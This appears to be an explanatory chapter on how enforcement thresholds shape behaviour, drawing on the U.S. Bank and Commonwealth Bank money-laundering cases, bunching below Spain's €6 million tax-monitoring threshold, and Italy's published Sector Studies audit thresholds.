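Another setting stopped the rules from producing a new alert on an account for 90 days after the previous one, whatever the customer did and even if the previous alert had led to a suspicious activity report. A consultant later examined three of the rules and estimated that this setting had suppressed thousands of alerts worth investigating in 2013 alone. A customer who knew about the setting could have triggered one alert and then acted for the next 90 days without triggering another.

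### Testing below the threshold

Starting in 2007 or earlier, U.S. Bank used below-threshold testing, at least for a while, to check what several of its rules were missing. Each month, investigators reviewed a small sample of cases that had fallen just short of triggering an alert, to see how many deserved a suspicious activity report. If almost none did, the threshold was probably low enough.

By October 2009, investigators had tested 47 such cases that year and filed reports on 17 of them. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme sent these numbers to the chief compliance officer in a memorandum that gave the rate as 26%, although 17 out of 47 is 36%. The programme head also warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the bank should review more alerts, and asked for a meeting about staffing, but got no answer. After a second memorandum in April 2010, the bank hired two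 more investigators.

In November 2011, the employee in charge of the tests reported that 30% to 80% of reviewed cases had led to reports over the past year, depending on the rule. The figures covered only the four rules the bank tested. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the average as 50%, so two extra reviews just below the threshold would have produced about one extra report.

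The staff who set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but they did not have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, the reason was that most of the suspicious customers the tests found would eventually cross the threshold anyway. A small internal sample had shown that fewer than half did, and it did not show how long they took. The bank later admitted that it stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it did not have the staff to deal with.

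Below-threshold testing is a good way to tell whether a threshold should be lowered slightly. It compares the effort of one more review with what that review is likely to find. At U.S. Bank, the answer was fairly clear even though the samples were small. If the 47 cases were a random sample, the true rate was probably between about 24% and 50%. A much larger sample would have narrowed that range without making the threshold look better.

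The tests could not show how much suspicious activity the bank was missing in total. The 47 cases were all less than 10% outside the threshold. Accounts further from it may have been much less suspicious, or may have involved crimes that the rules scored too low. A launderer who split cash into very small deposits, for example, might have been too far from the threshold to be sampled. A random sample of all the bank's accounts could include such launderers, but if one account in 10,000 is suspicious, a sample of 47 will almost certainly contain no suspicious accounts.

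In October 2015, U.S. Bank agreed with the OCC to review old transactions, mostly in six-month periods, using its corrected methods. This look-back produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late suspicious activity reports, covering $719,465,772. The ratio of reports to alerts was about 9%, far below the 30% to 80% in the tests. The look-back also covered problems other than alert thresholds, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a lower rate when a search goes well beyond the cases that only just missed an alert.

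The $719 million is a poor estimate of what the caps alone concealed. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. Another 162, covering more than $380 million, came from reviews of high-risk customers and of businesses that used the bank's cash vaults. But the look-back examined only part of the period when the caps were in force, so the full number of missed reports must have been higher.

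The remaining 431 reports concerned Western Union transfers. Non-customers could send money through Western Union at U.S. Bank branches, and SearchSpace did not process their transfers. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transactions worth $582 million, about half of them from non-customers. Below-threshold testing cannot find activity like this, because a transaction the software never processes has no score that could fall just below a threshold.

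The results are also harder to interpret if customers know the threshold, because a high rate of suspicious cases just below it may reflect bunching. Lowering the threshold might then lead the same people to choose slightly lower amounts. U.S. Bank's alert thresholds were hidden, and those under a cap varied, so its results probably reflect thresholds that were too high rather than bunching.

A suspicious activity report does not establish that a crime occurred. The tests measured how often the bank's own investigators thought a case was worth reporting, and nobody has published how many of those cases involved a crime.

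In February 2018, U.S. Bancorp agreed to a penalty of $528 million, and prosecutors agreed to defer two criminal charges for two years. The penalty included $75 million from the OCC, according to the prosecutors' *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN assessed a further $185 million but settled for $70 million on condition that the parent company paid its share. With a Federal Reserve penalty, the total came to $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' note *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018).

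The punishment was partly for concealment. The chief compliance officer had removed references to the caps from a presentation meant for the chief executive, and told new managers that the OCC already knew how the bank monitored transactions. FinCEN later fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000, noting that subordinates had warned him about the caps.

### Cash machines without a teller

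U.S. Bank missed suspicious activity largely because of its own choices, and its customers could go unnoticed without clever tactics. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, criminals worked around a published threshold, and new machines made this much easier.

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced five machines that could count cash and credit it to an account at once. Anyone with a card from any bank could pay money into a Commonwealth Bank account at any hour without showing who they were, and the money was immediately available to send abroad. The machines took in A$868,825 that month. In May 2017 the bank had 805 machines, which took in about A$1.7 billion.

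These figures come from facts that Commonwealth Bank of Australia agreed with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, and published with *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018). The bank admitted that it had not assessed the machines' money-laundering risk before introducing them. It assessed the risk as high in July 2015 but added no suitable controls. A year later it again rated the machines as inherently high-risk but concluded that its monitoring software reduced the risk to low.

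Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more, while U.S. banks must report only those above US$10,000. A teller who takes A$9,900 from the same nervous person three times in a week may become suspicious even though no deposit reaches the threshold. With deposit machines, no teller was there to notice, so the reporting threshold was the main check at the moment of deposit. Any other check depended on software and staff reviewing the account afterwards.

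The threshold reporting also failed to work properly for almost three years. The software found cash deposits by searching for two transaction codes. In November 2012, the bank introduced a third code for some deposits to remove an error message in online banking, but nobody added it to the search. As a result, the bank sent 53,506 reports late, about 95% of those due for cash paid into the machines in that period. The late reports covered deposits worth A$624.7 million. AUSTRAC found the problem in August 2015, when it could not find reports on two large deposits that the bank had mentioned in another document.

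A separate error weakened the monitoring that should have caught smaller deposits. In October 2012, staff merged data from two systems, and the field showing whether an account was personal or commercial was left blank for 778,370 accounts. Many monitoring rules depended on that field, so alerts on these accounts did not appear as intended, in some cases for up to three years. Nobody knows how many suspicious transactions the bank missed as a result.

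Below-threshold testing would have been little help with either fault. The missing cash reports were for deposits at or above the threshold, and accounts with a blank field might match no rule. The bank now compares its records of large machine deposits with the reports it has prepared, and checks every week for blank fields. These simple checks test whether the monitoring is running, which a bank needs to know before it can judge where a threshold should be.

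### How the syndicates used the machines

AUSTRAC's *Amended Statement of Claim* (2017) describes a syndicate that paid A$20.6 million into 30 accounts, all but one in false names, between December 2014 and August 2015. The syndicate made 2,525 deposits, 2,462 of them below A$10,000, and sent nearly all the money abroad. Two men later went to prison. These details are AUSTRAC's allegations. Commonwealth Bank did not admit everything in the claim, but it admitted that syndicates had laundered several million dollars through its machines.

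The average deposit was about A$8,200. This looks like typical splitting, but the machines also kept deposits small because they accepted no more than 200 notes at a time. If the syndicate was using A$50 notes, a full load came to exactly A$10,000, and leaving out one note was enough to avoid a report. Staying below the threshold would then have required almost no extra trips.

Other launderers took less care to stay below the threshold. AUSTRAC counted A$44.8 million in machine deposits to accounts involved in criminal cases. Of this, A$26.8 million arrived in amounts below A$10,000, and the other 40% was in deposits large enough to require a report. A second syndicate made the deposits behind 178 of the late reports. These deposits totalled A$1,780,030, so almost every one must have been for exactly A$10,000. Perhaps the syndicate's members were depositing as many A$50 notes as the machines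 would accept at once, or they may have wrongly thought that only larger amounts triggered a report.

Neither syndicate seems to have been as well informed as the K/c model assumes, and neither is likely to have known that the reporting software was broken. The first took some trouble to avoid a report that the bank probably would not have sent on time anyway, because of the coding error. The second deposited the exact amount that should have triggered a report.

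The bank's monitoring flagged some of the splitting. According to AUSTRAC, it raised alerts on one of the first syndicate's accounts on 21 January 2015, but nobody reviewed them until 10 April. Four days later the bank reported a suspicious pattern across 16 accounts. By the end of June, another A$9.24 million had gone into 15 of them. Only one of the 16 accounts was in a real name. When the bank decided to close that account, it gave the customer 30 days' notice, and another A$49,880 came in before the bank blocked it.

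At Commonwealth Bank, the threshold was low enough to trigger alerts, but the bank was slow to review them. A lower threshold would have produced more alerts and probably longer delays, unless the bank had also hired more reviewers. U.S. Bank's caps suppressed many alerts, which avoided a visible backlog of this kind.

Commonwealth Bank also had a quiet period, similar to U.S. Bank's 90 days. After staff reported a customer's suspicious behaviour, they did not report similar behaviour on the same account for three months. They had misunderstood the law, which required a new report each time. The bank admitted 40 such breaches, and in 22 of them it never filed a report.

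In June 2018 the court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million, the amount the bank and AUSTRAC had agreed on. This was about 7% of the bank's profit in the 2017 financial year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018) found that none of the breaches was deliberate. The bank denied AUSTRAC's other allegations, and AUSTRAC did not pursue them.

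### Daily limits on deposits

AUSTRAC had warned banks in December 2015 that launderers could exploit machines with no daily limit on cash deposits. Commonwealth Bank introduced its first limit in November 2017, three months after AUSTRAC sued. A person using one of the bank's cards could pay no more than A$20,000 a day into personal accounts. The limit did not cover business accounts or cards from other banks, and several people with different cards could still pay into the same account.

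In April 2018 the bank applied the limit to the account receiving the money, so most accounts could take in no more than A$10,000 a day through the machines, however many cards people used. Some businesses got a higher limit because they needed to bank large takings outside branch hours. The change works like an aggregation rule, except that the machine rejects the excess cash instead of reporting it.

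The first syndicate's transfers give a rough idea of what this limit would have done. On 30 June 2015, it sent A$897,709 abroad from 14 accounts, using cash deposited that day and the day before. Under a limit of A$10,000 per account per day, those accounts could have received at most A$280,000 through the machines over the two days.

The limit looks weaker over a longer period. In the first half of 2015, the 16 accounts that the bank reported in April received a combined average of about A$79,000 a day, and the limit would have allowed A$160,000. A syndicate could have moved the same total within the limit by spreading its deposits more evenly or opening more accounts. After the bank acted against the first group of accounts, the actual syndicate laundered another A$4.78 million through 11 new ones, all in false names that had passed the bank's online checks.

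The bank accepted that introducing limits earlier would have disrupted the laundering. It would have made the laundering slower and take more work. Limits also send people with larger sums back to a branch, and when the bank introduced them, it reminded branch staff to watch for customers splitting their cash.

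## Spanish firms that report just under the €6 million monitoring threshold

Court files on banks describe the customers who were noticed, but rarely show how many others changed their deposits. Company accounts are better for measuring how many respond. Spanish firms have to file accounts every year, and *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) uses them to study how firms respond to a threshold for closer monitoring by the tax authority.

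In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with more than €6.01 million (a billion pesetas) in annual revenue. The unit starts monitoring a firm the year after its revenue crosses the threshold, and also reviews its tax returns for the year it crossed. A firm leaves the unit if its revenue falls back below the threshold.

The authority's software checks every firm's return for errors in the same way and compares it with what customers, suppliers and banks have reported. When the software finds a discrepancy, somebody has to investigate it. The unit that handles large firms has more auditors per firm than the rest of the tax authority, and they have more experience, according to Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's 2015 working paper of the same title.

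The main taxes have the same rates on both sides of the monitoring threshold, but a tax break for small firms could also have given firms a reason to report less revenue. It cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 30% on roughly the first €90,000 of profit, so a firm that grew too large for it lost up to about €4,500 a year. The government moved the revenue threshold for this tax break several times, from €1.5 million in 1999 to €8 million in 2005. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's 2017 online appendix to the study shows that firms did not bunch at any of these thresholds except in 2004, when it happened to be €6 million. Firms would have had to change the same revenue figure to stay under either threshold, so the K/c model implies that they considered closer monitoring worse than losing the tax break.

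### From a spike to an amount in euros

The data contain 285,570 yearly records from 1995 to 2007 for firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million, and cover roughly 80% of firms that size. A chart of revenue has a spike just below €6 million and a dip just above it. The height of the spike doesn't measure how many firms moved below the threshold, because some firms really do have sales of €5.95 million.

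To estimate the number, economists count the firms in narrow revenue bins and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold. The curve's values in the omitted bins are an estimate of how many firms would have been there without the threshold. Subtracting these values from the observed counts gives an excess below the threshold and a shortage above it.

Here is an example with invented counts. The bins are €100,000 wide and the curve is flat.

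| Reported revenue (€ million) | Smooth curve | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 to 5.8 | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| 5.8 to 5.9 | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| 5.9 to 6.0 | 200 | 320 | +120 |
| 6.0 to 6.1 | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| 6.1 to 6.2 | 200 | 155 | −45 |
| 6.2 to 6.3 | 200 | 165 | −35 |
| 6.3 to 6.4 | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| 6.4 to 6.5 | 200 | 190 | −10 |

There are 160 more firms than expected below the threshold and 160 fewer above it. The two totals should match if firms only moved down and none closed, so economists choose where the gap in the curve ends by extending it upwards until the totals are about equal.

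The last step converts firms into euros. If every €100,000 of revenue normally contains 200 firms, then 160 firms would fill a band of

160 / 200 × €100,000 = €80,000.

The excess is as large as it would be if every firm within €80,000 of the threshold had moved below it.

In the example, though, most firms did not move, since the first bin above the threshold still has 150 of its 200 firms. If only one firm in four moves, the band must be four times as wide, or €320,000, to supply the same 160 firms. The observed counts rejoin the curve at €6.5 million, so the firms that moved came from at most €500,000 above the threshold.

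Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez counted firms in revenue bins €60,101 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the range from €5.70 million to €6.53 million. The excess of firms just below the threshold was about as large as the number the curve predicts for two bins, which implies that firms lowered their reported revenue by €121,000, or 2%. Allowing for firms that did not adjust their reported revenue raises the estimate to €382,000, and the point where the counts rejoin the curve gives an upper limit of about €520,000. In the 2015 version of the paper, they estimate that about 250 firms a year bunched below the threshold.

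The smaller figure is strictly the width of a band, although Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez interpret it as the average cut in reported revenue. A firm in the middle of the band needs to cut only half that much to reach the threshold.

### The unseen part of the curve

Nobody can observe what firms near the threshold would have reported without it. In the invented example, a straight line that falls from 214 firms in the first bin to 186 in the last would also balance, with 130 extra firms below the threshold and 130 missing above it. With the same observed counts, this line gives an estimate of about €62,000 instead of €80,000. Data on firms further from the threshold can help us choose between the two lines, but can't rule out that the true line bends inside the gap.

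Goff's *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022) accepts bunching as compelling evidence of some response, as long as the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. The size of the response is much harder to establish. Goff cites a 2021 paper by Blomquist and colleagues showing that, in the standard model, nobody can calculate the exact size without strong assumptions about the unobserved part of the distribution. Goff complains that many researchers acknowledge this problem and then fit a polynomial anyway. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) also concludes that the data cannot determine which method makes the right assumption.

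The original proof of this problem concerned kinks, where the marginal tax rate or cost changes at a threshold. A notch, where the total tax or cost jumps, provides one more piece of evidence. The upper edge of the gap it leaves in the distribution should show how far above the threshold firms would have reported if they hadn't moved below it. But the Spanish data show only a shallow dip with no clear upper edge, and where the dip ends depends on the curve used to estimate the distribution without the threshold.

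Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tried 12 combinations of curve and gap, which gave estimates between €106,000 and €151,000. All 12 used a polynomial, so they tested only part of the assumption. In the 2015 version of the paper, they estimated €94,000 from the same 285,570 records. The published standard error of €7,000 therefore understates how uncertain the figure is.

Goff recommends comparing the curve with a real distribution from another place, or from before the threshold existed. This is difficult in Spain because the unit and the data both start in 1995 and the threshold did not move during the study. Navarre and the Basque Country, which have their own tax authorities, are an imperfect comparison because the national unit also monitors some large firms there and the regions show modest bunching too.

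The bunching itself is much more secure than its size in euros. It appears in every one of the 13 years.

### Sales that leave a paper trail

Extra auditors should increase the risk of detection more for a wholesaler than for a restaurant. When a wholesaler sells to a shop, the shop records the purchase so that it can reclaim the value added tax (VAT), and an auditor can compare that record with the wholesaler's. Someone who eats in a restaurant has no such reason to keep the receipt.

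Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez repeated the estimate for each of 16 sectors. The estimate was €203,000 in specialised construction, €161,000 in transport and €138,000 in wholesale trade, but €95,000 in restaurants and hotels and €81,000 in retail. On average, the estimate is about €7,000 lower for every additional ten percentage points of a sector's sales that go to consumers.

The pattern is fairly loose, and there are only 16 sectors. The share of sales to consumers accounts for 29% of the variation between them, compared with only 2% for the typical number of employees and 6% for the value of fixed assets. Differences in firm size are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

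This does not mean that builders evade more tax than restaurants. A restaurant that hides a lot of cash sales may have little reason to avoid the unit, because the unit's auditors could not find those sales either.

### Hidden sales or smaller firms?

A firm with sales of €6.2 million can get down to the €6 million threshold by turning away €200,000 of business, which economists call a real response, or by leaving €200,000 of sales out of its accounts, which they call a reporting response. The bunching estimate cannot distinguish between the two responses.

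The firm's costs may help show whether it hid sales or made fewer. Say it sells €6.2 million of goods and buys €4.8 million of materials. If it hides €200,000 of sales, materials rise from 77% of its reported revenue to 80%. If it sells less, it also buys less, and the percentage need not rise. In Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez's model, the percentage would then be lower than at firms with similar revenue, because a firm that could have grown larger is more productive and needs fewer inputs for the same output.

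Spending on materials falls from almost 80% of reported revenue just below the threshold to 78% just above it, which is consistent with firms below the threshold hiding sales. But wages rise from 10% to 11%, and hidden sales alone would make them fall too. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue that firms that hide sales also pay some wages off the books and overstate what they buy.

That is plausible, but another possibility is that firms with few staff and large purchases bunch more because they find it easier to adjust their revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this second explanation because firms in sectors with more employees per firm bunch about as much as those in other sectors. Their test is indirect, since firms within the same sector could still differ in this way.

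The profit figures are better evidence of evasion. Taxable profit averages about 5% of revenue below the threshold and 6% above it, and the gap persists well away from the threshold, where there is no bunching. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez find similar gaps when they look at five broad sectors separately. Firms above €6 million probably report a fifth more profit relative to revenue because they face a better-staffed tax office, not because they are more profitable. This is evidence that smaller firms hide profits in general, but it does not prove that the firms in the spike got there by hiding sales.

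Some firms may instead have split into smaller companies to stay under the threshold. The unit applies the threshold to each company separately, unless the companies belong to a consolidated tax group, which requires the parent to own at least 75% of the subsidiary. An owner with €8 million in sales could divide them equally between two companies and stay outside the unit. The evidence that Spanish firms do this is anecdotal. The bunching estimate would not include such a pair, because neither company reports sales near €6 million.

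In a laboratory, researchers can see both what people earn and what they report. For *Tax Notches in the Lab*, Bernasconi, Buso and colleagues (2025) recruited 510 students in Venice and gave them two minutes a round to drag sliders to the middle of a bar, for €1 a slider. Some paid 40% tax on all their earnings, while others paid 10% if they earned up to €10 and 40% on the whole amount if they earned more. Under the second scheme, a student who placed 15 sliders kept €9, the same as one who stopped at ten. Two more groups faced the same taxes but could report less than they had earned, with a 10% chance of an audit and a fine of twice the unpaid tax if caught.

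When students faced the notch and could not cheat, they stopped at exactly ten sliders in 24% of rounds. When they could cheat, they stopped there in 10% of rounds, but about 24% of their reports were for exactly €10. Bernasconi and colleagues compared these reports with those of students who could cheat under the flat 40% tax, and attributed 43% of the excess at €10 to changes in effort and 57% to changes in reporting.

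The changes in reporting mostly reduced evasion. They came from students who earned more than €10 and would have reported less than that under the flat tax. The low rate encouraged them to report more, up to the threshold. On average, students hid 39% of their earnings with the notch and 49% without it.

This increase in honesty probably does not apply to Spain. Tax rates there are the same on both sides of the threshold, so a firm that reports €5 million gains nothing by reporting €5.9 million. An Italian scheme does give firms a reason to report more, because its safe side is above the threshold. The 43% is more relevant because it shows that people may do less work even when they could easily lie. At a profit margin of 5%, turning away €200,000 of sales might cost a Spanish firm only about €10,000. The high materials ratio still makes hidden sales the more likely explanation for most of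 the bunching, but some of these firms may really have stayed small.

### The case for watching smaller firms

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that extending the unit's closer monitoring to smaller firms would bring substantial welfare gains. The gains come from the effort firms would no longer put into evasion, such as keeping a second set of books or refusing card payments. They do not count the extra tax as a gain, because it only moves money from firms to the state.

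That effort is hard to measure, so in the 2015 version Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez infer it from firms that stayed just above the threshold. Such a firm could have escaped the unit and saved about €19,500 a year in corporate tax by reporting slightly less revenue. Since it didn't, they reason that hiding the money would have cost it at least that much. From this they estimate a gain of between €3,300 and €57,000 for each firm added to the unit; the higher figure also includes VAT and payroll tax. Monitoring each added firm costs only €250 to €333, based on the salaries of 125 auditors who watch about 30,000 firms.

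The inference is shaky, because some of the firms that stayed may not have known about the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the time firms spend answering auditors' questions. Even so, the lowest estimate of the gain is about ten times the highest estimate of the cost, which leaves room for a fairly large error.

The calculation covers one additional firm. If Spain lowered the threshold to €5 million, firms would presumably bunch just below €5 million instead. The 2015 version estimates that evasion by the firms that bunch below €6 million costs between €4.4 million and €14.3 million a year. A lower threshold could well increase that cost, because more firms have revenue near €5 million than near €6 million.

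## Italy's published audit thresholds for small firms

In 1998 Italy introduced a scheme in which the tax authority told each small firm how much revenue it expected the firm to declare. A firm that declared at least that much lowered its risk of an audit, so the safe side was above the threshold, unlike in Spain.

The scheme, known as the Sector Studies (*studi di settore*), applied to self-employed people, partnerships and companies with annual revenue up to about €5.2 million. In 2004 it covered around 4 million taxpayers, or 70% of Italian firms, according to Santoro's *Taxpayers' Choices Under Studi di Settore* (2008).

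Every year these firms reported their costs, staff, equipment and premises. A publicly owned company, SOSE, used past reports to estimate how much revenue usually goes with each of these inputs in each sector. A formula multiplied a firm's inputs by these estimates and added up the results to get its presumed revenue, which was its threshold. As an invented example, suppose the formula for cafés adds €1.50 for every euro spent on ingredients, €20,000 for each employee and €1,000 for each table. A café that reports €30,000 of ingredients, two employees and 15 tables has a presumed revenue of €45,000 + €40,000 + €15,000 = €100,000.

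The tax authority released a free program called Gerico each spring. The café's owner typed in the figures, saw the €100,000, and had until the deadline in June or September to decide how much revenue to declare. The tax year had ended months earlier, so the café could no longer change what it had sold.

Declaring its presumed revenue exempted a firm only from audits based on the Sector Studies. The authority could still audit the firm for other reasons, but that risk was the same above and below the threshold.

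Most tax agencies hide the rules they use to choose whom to audit. American taxpayers know that the IRS selects returns using a computer-generated score, but the IRS does not reveal the formula (Santoro and Fiorio, *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, 2011).

### Who declares more and who declares less

When an audit threshold is published, some firms learn that their audit risk is higher than they thought, and others learn that it is lower. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) models how each group responds.

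In their model, a firm hides an amount e of its revenue and saves tax on it at the rate τ. With probability p the authority audits the firm, finds everything and charges γ times the evaded tax. Hiding revenue also has a cost c(e), such as keeping a second set of books, and each further euro is harder to hide than the last. The firm stops when the expected saving on one more euro equals the cost of hiding it:

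τ(1 − γp) = c′(e)

Suppose the tax rate is 40% and a firm that is caught pays twice the tax it evaded. Hiding one more euro costs the firm 2 cents for every €1,000 it already hides. If the threshold is secret and every firm expects a 15% risk of an audit, the expected saving is 40 × (1 − 0.30) = 28 cents per euro. Every firm therefore hides €14,000, the point at which hiding another euro also costs 28 cents.

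Now the authority publishes a threshold of €100,000, with an audit risk of 20% below it and 10% at or above it. A firm would hide €12,000 at a 20% audit risk and €16,000 at a 10% risk. The table shows five firms with the same reported inputs, and so the same threshold, but different true revenues.

| True revenue | Declared if the threshold is secret | Declared if it is published | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
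| €90,000 | €76,000 | €78,000 | +€2,000 |
| €107,000 | €93,000 | €100,000 | +€7,000 |
| €110,000 | €96,000 | €100,000 | +€4,000 |
| €115,000 | €101,000 | €100,000 | −€1,000 |
| €130,000 | €116,000 | €114,000 | −€2,000 |

The firm with €107,000 in true revenue changes its declaration the most. If it hid €12,000 and declared €95,000, below the threshold, it would expect to save €2,880 in tax and spend €1,440 on hiding the money, for a gain of €1,440. If it declares €100,000, it hides only €7,000, but its expected gain rises to €1,750 because the audit risk is lower. Every firm with true revenue between about €105,400 and €116,000 bunches at the €100,000 threshold.

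The last two firms declare less than before. They were already declaring more than €100,000, and they learn from the published thresholds that this is safer than they had thought.

Together the five firms declare €10,000 more, but five more firms like the last one would cancel the gain. Whether publication pays therefore depends on how many firms are just within reach of the threshold and how many are far above it. Di Gregorio and colleagues derive a condition for the simplest case, in which the authority slightly lowers the audit risk at and above the threshold and leaves it unchanged below. Declared revenue rises if

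e × f > 1 − F

where e is the amount each firm hid before, f is the density of firms whose true revenue is e above the threshold, and F is the share of firms with less than that. The left side measures the gain from firms that move up to the threshold, and the right side the loss from firms that can now hide more. A high enough threshold always meets the condition, because almost no firms are above it, but then few firms move and the gain is small.

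### Optimal audits and the authority's promise

In some economic theory, a published threshold is the best audit rule under certain assumptions. Di Gregorio and colleagues attribute this result to Reinganum and Wilde (1985) and Sánchez and Sobel (1993). In 2006, Edward Lazear asked a similar question about announced enforcement in other fields, such as speeding.

In the version that Santoro and Fiorio summarise, the tax authority announces an income threshold before anyone files. It audits reports below the threshold often enough to make underreporting unprofitable, and never audits reports at or above it. If hiding money costs nothing and the penalty is twice the evaded tax, an audit probability of one half is enough. Everyone whose true income is below the threshold then reports it honestly, and everyone with a higher income reports exactly the threshold. With a threshold of €100,000, somebody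 who earns €130,000 can hide €30,000 without risking an audit.

If audits are expensive, it makes sense for a tax authority to concentrate them on low reports. Auditing low reports discourages everyone with a higher income from filing one, while auditing high reports discourages only the few people who earn even more.

The result depends above all on the authority committing itself to the rule. Once the reports are in, everybody below the threshold has told the truth, so auditing them recovers nothing. All the hidden income belongs to people who reported exactly the threshold or whose income was above it. An authority free to change its mind would audit these people and leave those below the threshold alone. If people expected this, they would no longer report the threshold to avoid an audit or fear one for reporting less, and the rule would stop working.

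If the tax authority does not commit to an audit rule in advance, the theory allows many equilibria. In one, every taxpayer hides the same amount of income, so the authority can work out each taxpayer's true income from the report.

Italy made its commitment in law, which is stronger than an announcement, but it covered only one kind of audit. The scheme also departed from the theory's assumption that taxpayers are risk-neutral and know the penalties. Santoro describes Italian penalties as the outcome of bargaining between the firm and the tax office. Audits were also far too rare to make firms below the threshold report honestly. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022) report that published audit figures imply an audit risk for 2007 to 2010 of about 10.5% below the threshold and 7.1% above it.

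Firms may have overestimated the risk of an audit. Santoro and Fiorio put it at only about 4% for manufacturing firms below the threshold, and report anecdotal evidence that tax consultants told clients an audit was "automatic". This exaggeration may have caused some of the scheme's early effect.

A tax authority that can predict revenue could also keep its predictions secret and use them to choose whom to audit. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues tested this approach on Italian sole proprietors. Replacing the least productive tenth of audits with ones chosen by a machine-learning model would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. But Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, find that when taxpayers know audits depend on a prediction, the prediction is best used to make them declare more. In their model, better targeting of audits brings in very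 little revenue. The two results are compatible because the 38% refers to evasion found by auditors, while Paradisi and Sartori's result mainly concerns what taxpayers declare before any audit.

### Bunching at the presumed revenue

Di Gregorio and colleagues had access to more than 26.6 million Sector Study files for 2007 to 2016, including every file from 2007 to 2010. In those first four years, more than ten times as many files fell between the threshold and 1% above it as expected from a smooth curve. The bunching method is the same as for Spain, but here the excess is above the threshold and the shortage is below it.

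In Spain it was hard to tell whether firms had hidden sales or actually sold less. The Italian timetable largely removes that problem, because firms learned their exact threshold only after the year was over. SOSE updated the formula at least every three years. If firms had been guessing their threshold from earlier years, bunching should have grown as they got used to each version, but it did not.

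In Italy, unlike in Spain, firms bunched more in sectors that sell to consumers. The measure of bunching averaged a little over 9 across sectors, and was about 5 higher for a sector that sells only to consumers than for one that sells only to other businesses. This makes sense if Italian firms reach the threshold by declaring sales they would otherwise hide, since shops and restaurants have more hidden sales to declare. Bunching was also stronger in provinces with more evasion of other taxes.

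Some firms, like the one with €115,000 in the example, come down to the threshold from above, so bunching can't show whether publication raised total revenue. To estimate the total, Di Gregorio and Paradisi divided individuals and partnerships into 300 groups by region, sector and size. For each group, they estimated the audit risks and costs of hiding revenue that best explained the bunching. On average, firms behaved as if the audit risk was 15.6% when they declared less than the threshold and 10.8% when they declared more. Di Gregorio and Paradisi then calculated what the same firms would have declared if they had all expected one constant risk.

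By this calculation, publishing the thresholds raised declared revenue by 6.3% if firms would otherwise have expected the higher audit risk, and by 7.7% if they would have expected the lower one. Firms that felt safer declared less, but this offset less than a fifth of the gains.

Nobody observed these firms under a secret threshold, so the comparison depends on the assumption that they would have expected the same audit risk whatever they declared. A café owner who knew that the authority predicted revenue, but didn't know the prediction, would probably expect a very low declaration to be riskier than a high one. For that owner, a hidden threshold is much like a random one and gives some reason to declare more. If many firms thought this way, the gain from publication was probably smaller than 6.3%.

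Di Gregorio and Paradisi consider their estimate conservative for another reason. Some firms may bunch because an audit is a nuisance even for an honest firm. These firms' hidden revenue would respond less to audit risk than the model assumes, and the losses above the threshold would be smaller. It is hard to say which of these errors is larger. The main text of the 2024 version omits the estimate and relies on a reform instead.

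### A larger reward for reaching the threshold

From 2011 Italy offered firms more protection from audits if they declared at least their presumed revenue and their accounts passed several plausibility tests. The authority gave up some other kinds of audit for these firms and had one year less to audit them. The government encouraged closer checks on firms that did not comply. This "reward regime" reached different sectors in different years, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare sectors already in it with those that would join later.

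Declared revenue was 2.4% higher in the first year after a sector joined and about 20.4% higher by the sixth. Profits, on which firms pay most of their tax, were on average 16.2% higher in each of the six years. That added up to about €33,700 in extra taxable profit for the average firm.

Firms that had declared less than the threshold raised their figures towards it, and those that had declared well above it lowered theirs, even though total declarations rose.

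This reform replaced a published threshold with a stronger published threshold, so it does not directly test keeping the threshold secret. Di Gregorio and colleagues use an argument about diminishing returns to draw a conclusion about secrecy from the reform. Suppose the gap in audit risk was five percentage points before the reform and eight after it. If each extra point adds less declared revenue than the point before, and going from five to eight raised declared revenue, then going from zero to five must have raised it too. A published threshold with a gap of five points would then be better than giving every firm the same risk, even if equal risk required more audits.

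Returns diminish in the model if audits are rare, if the reform lowered the audit risk above the threshold more than it raised the risk below, and if the number of firms does not fall too steeply just above the range where firms start to bunch. For normally distributed revenue with the threshold at the mean, the last condition requires only that firms hide less than one standard deviation of their true revenue. These conditions are plausible for small Italian firms. But the test compares the published threshold with an equal audit risk for every firm, which is closer to choosing firms at random than to keeping a threshold hidden.

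The size of the effect is a little suspicious. The reform raised declared revenue by about 12% on average, while the earlier estimate for the effect of publishing the thresholds at all was at most 7.7%. With diminishing returns, the extra protection should add less than the original threshold did, unless it greatly widened the gap in risk. The two estimates don't contradict each other outright, because they cover different firms and the reform also tightened the accounting tests.

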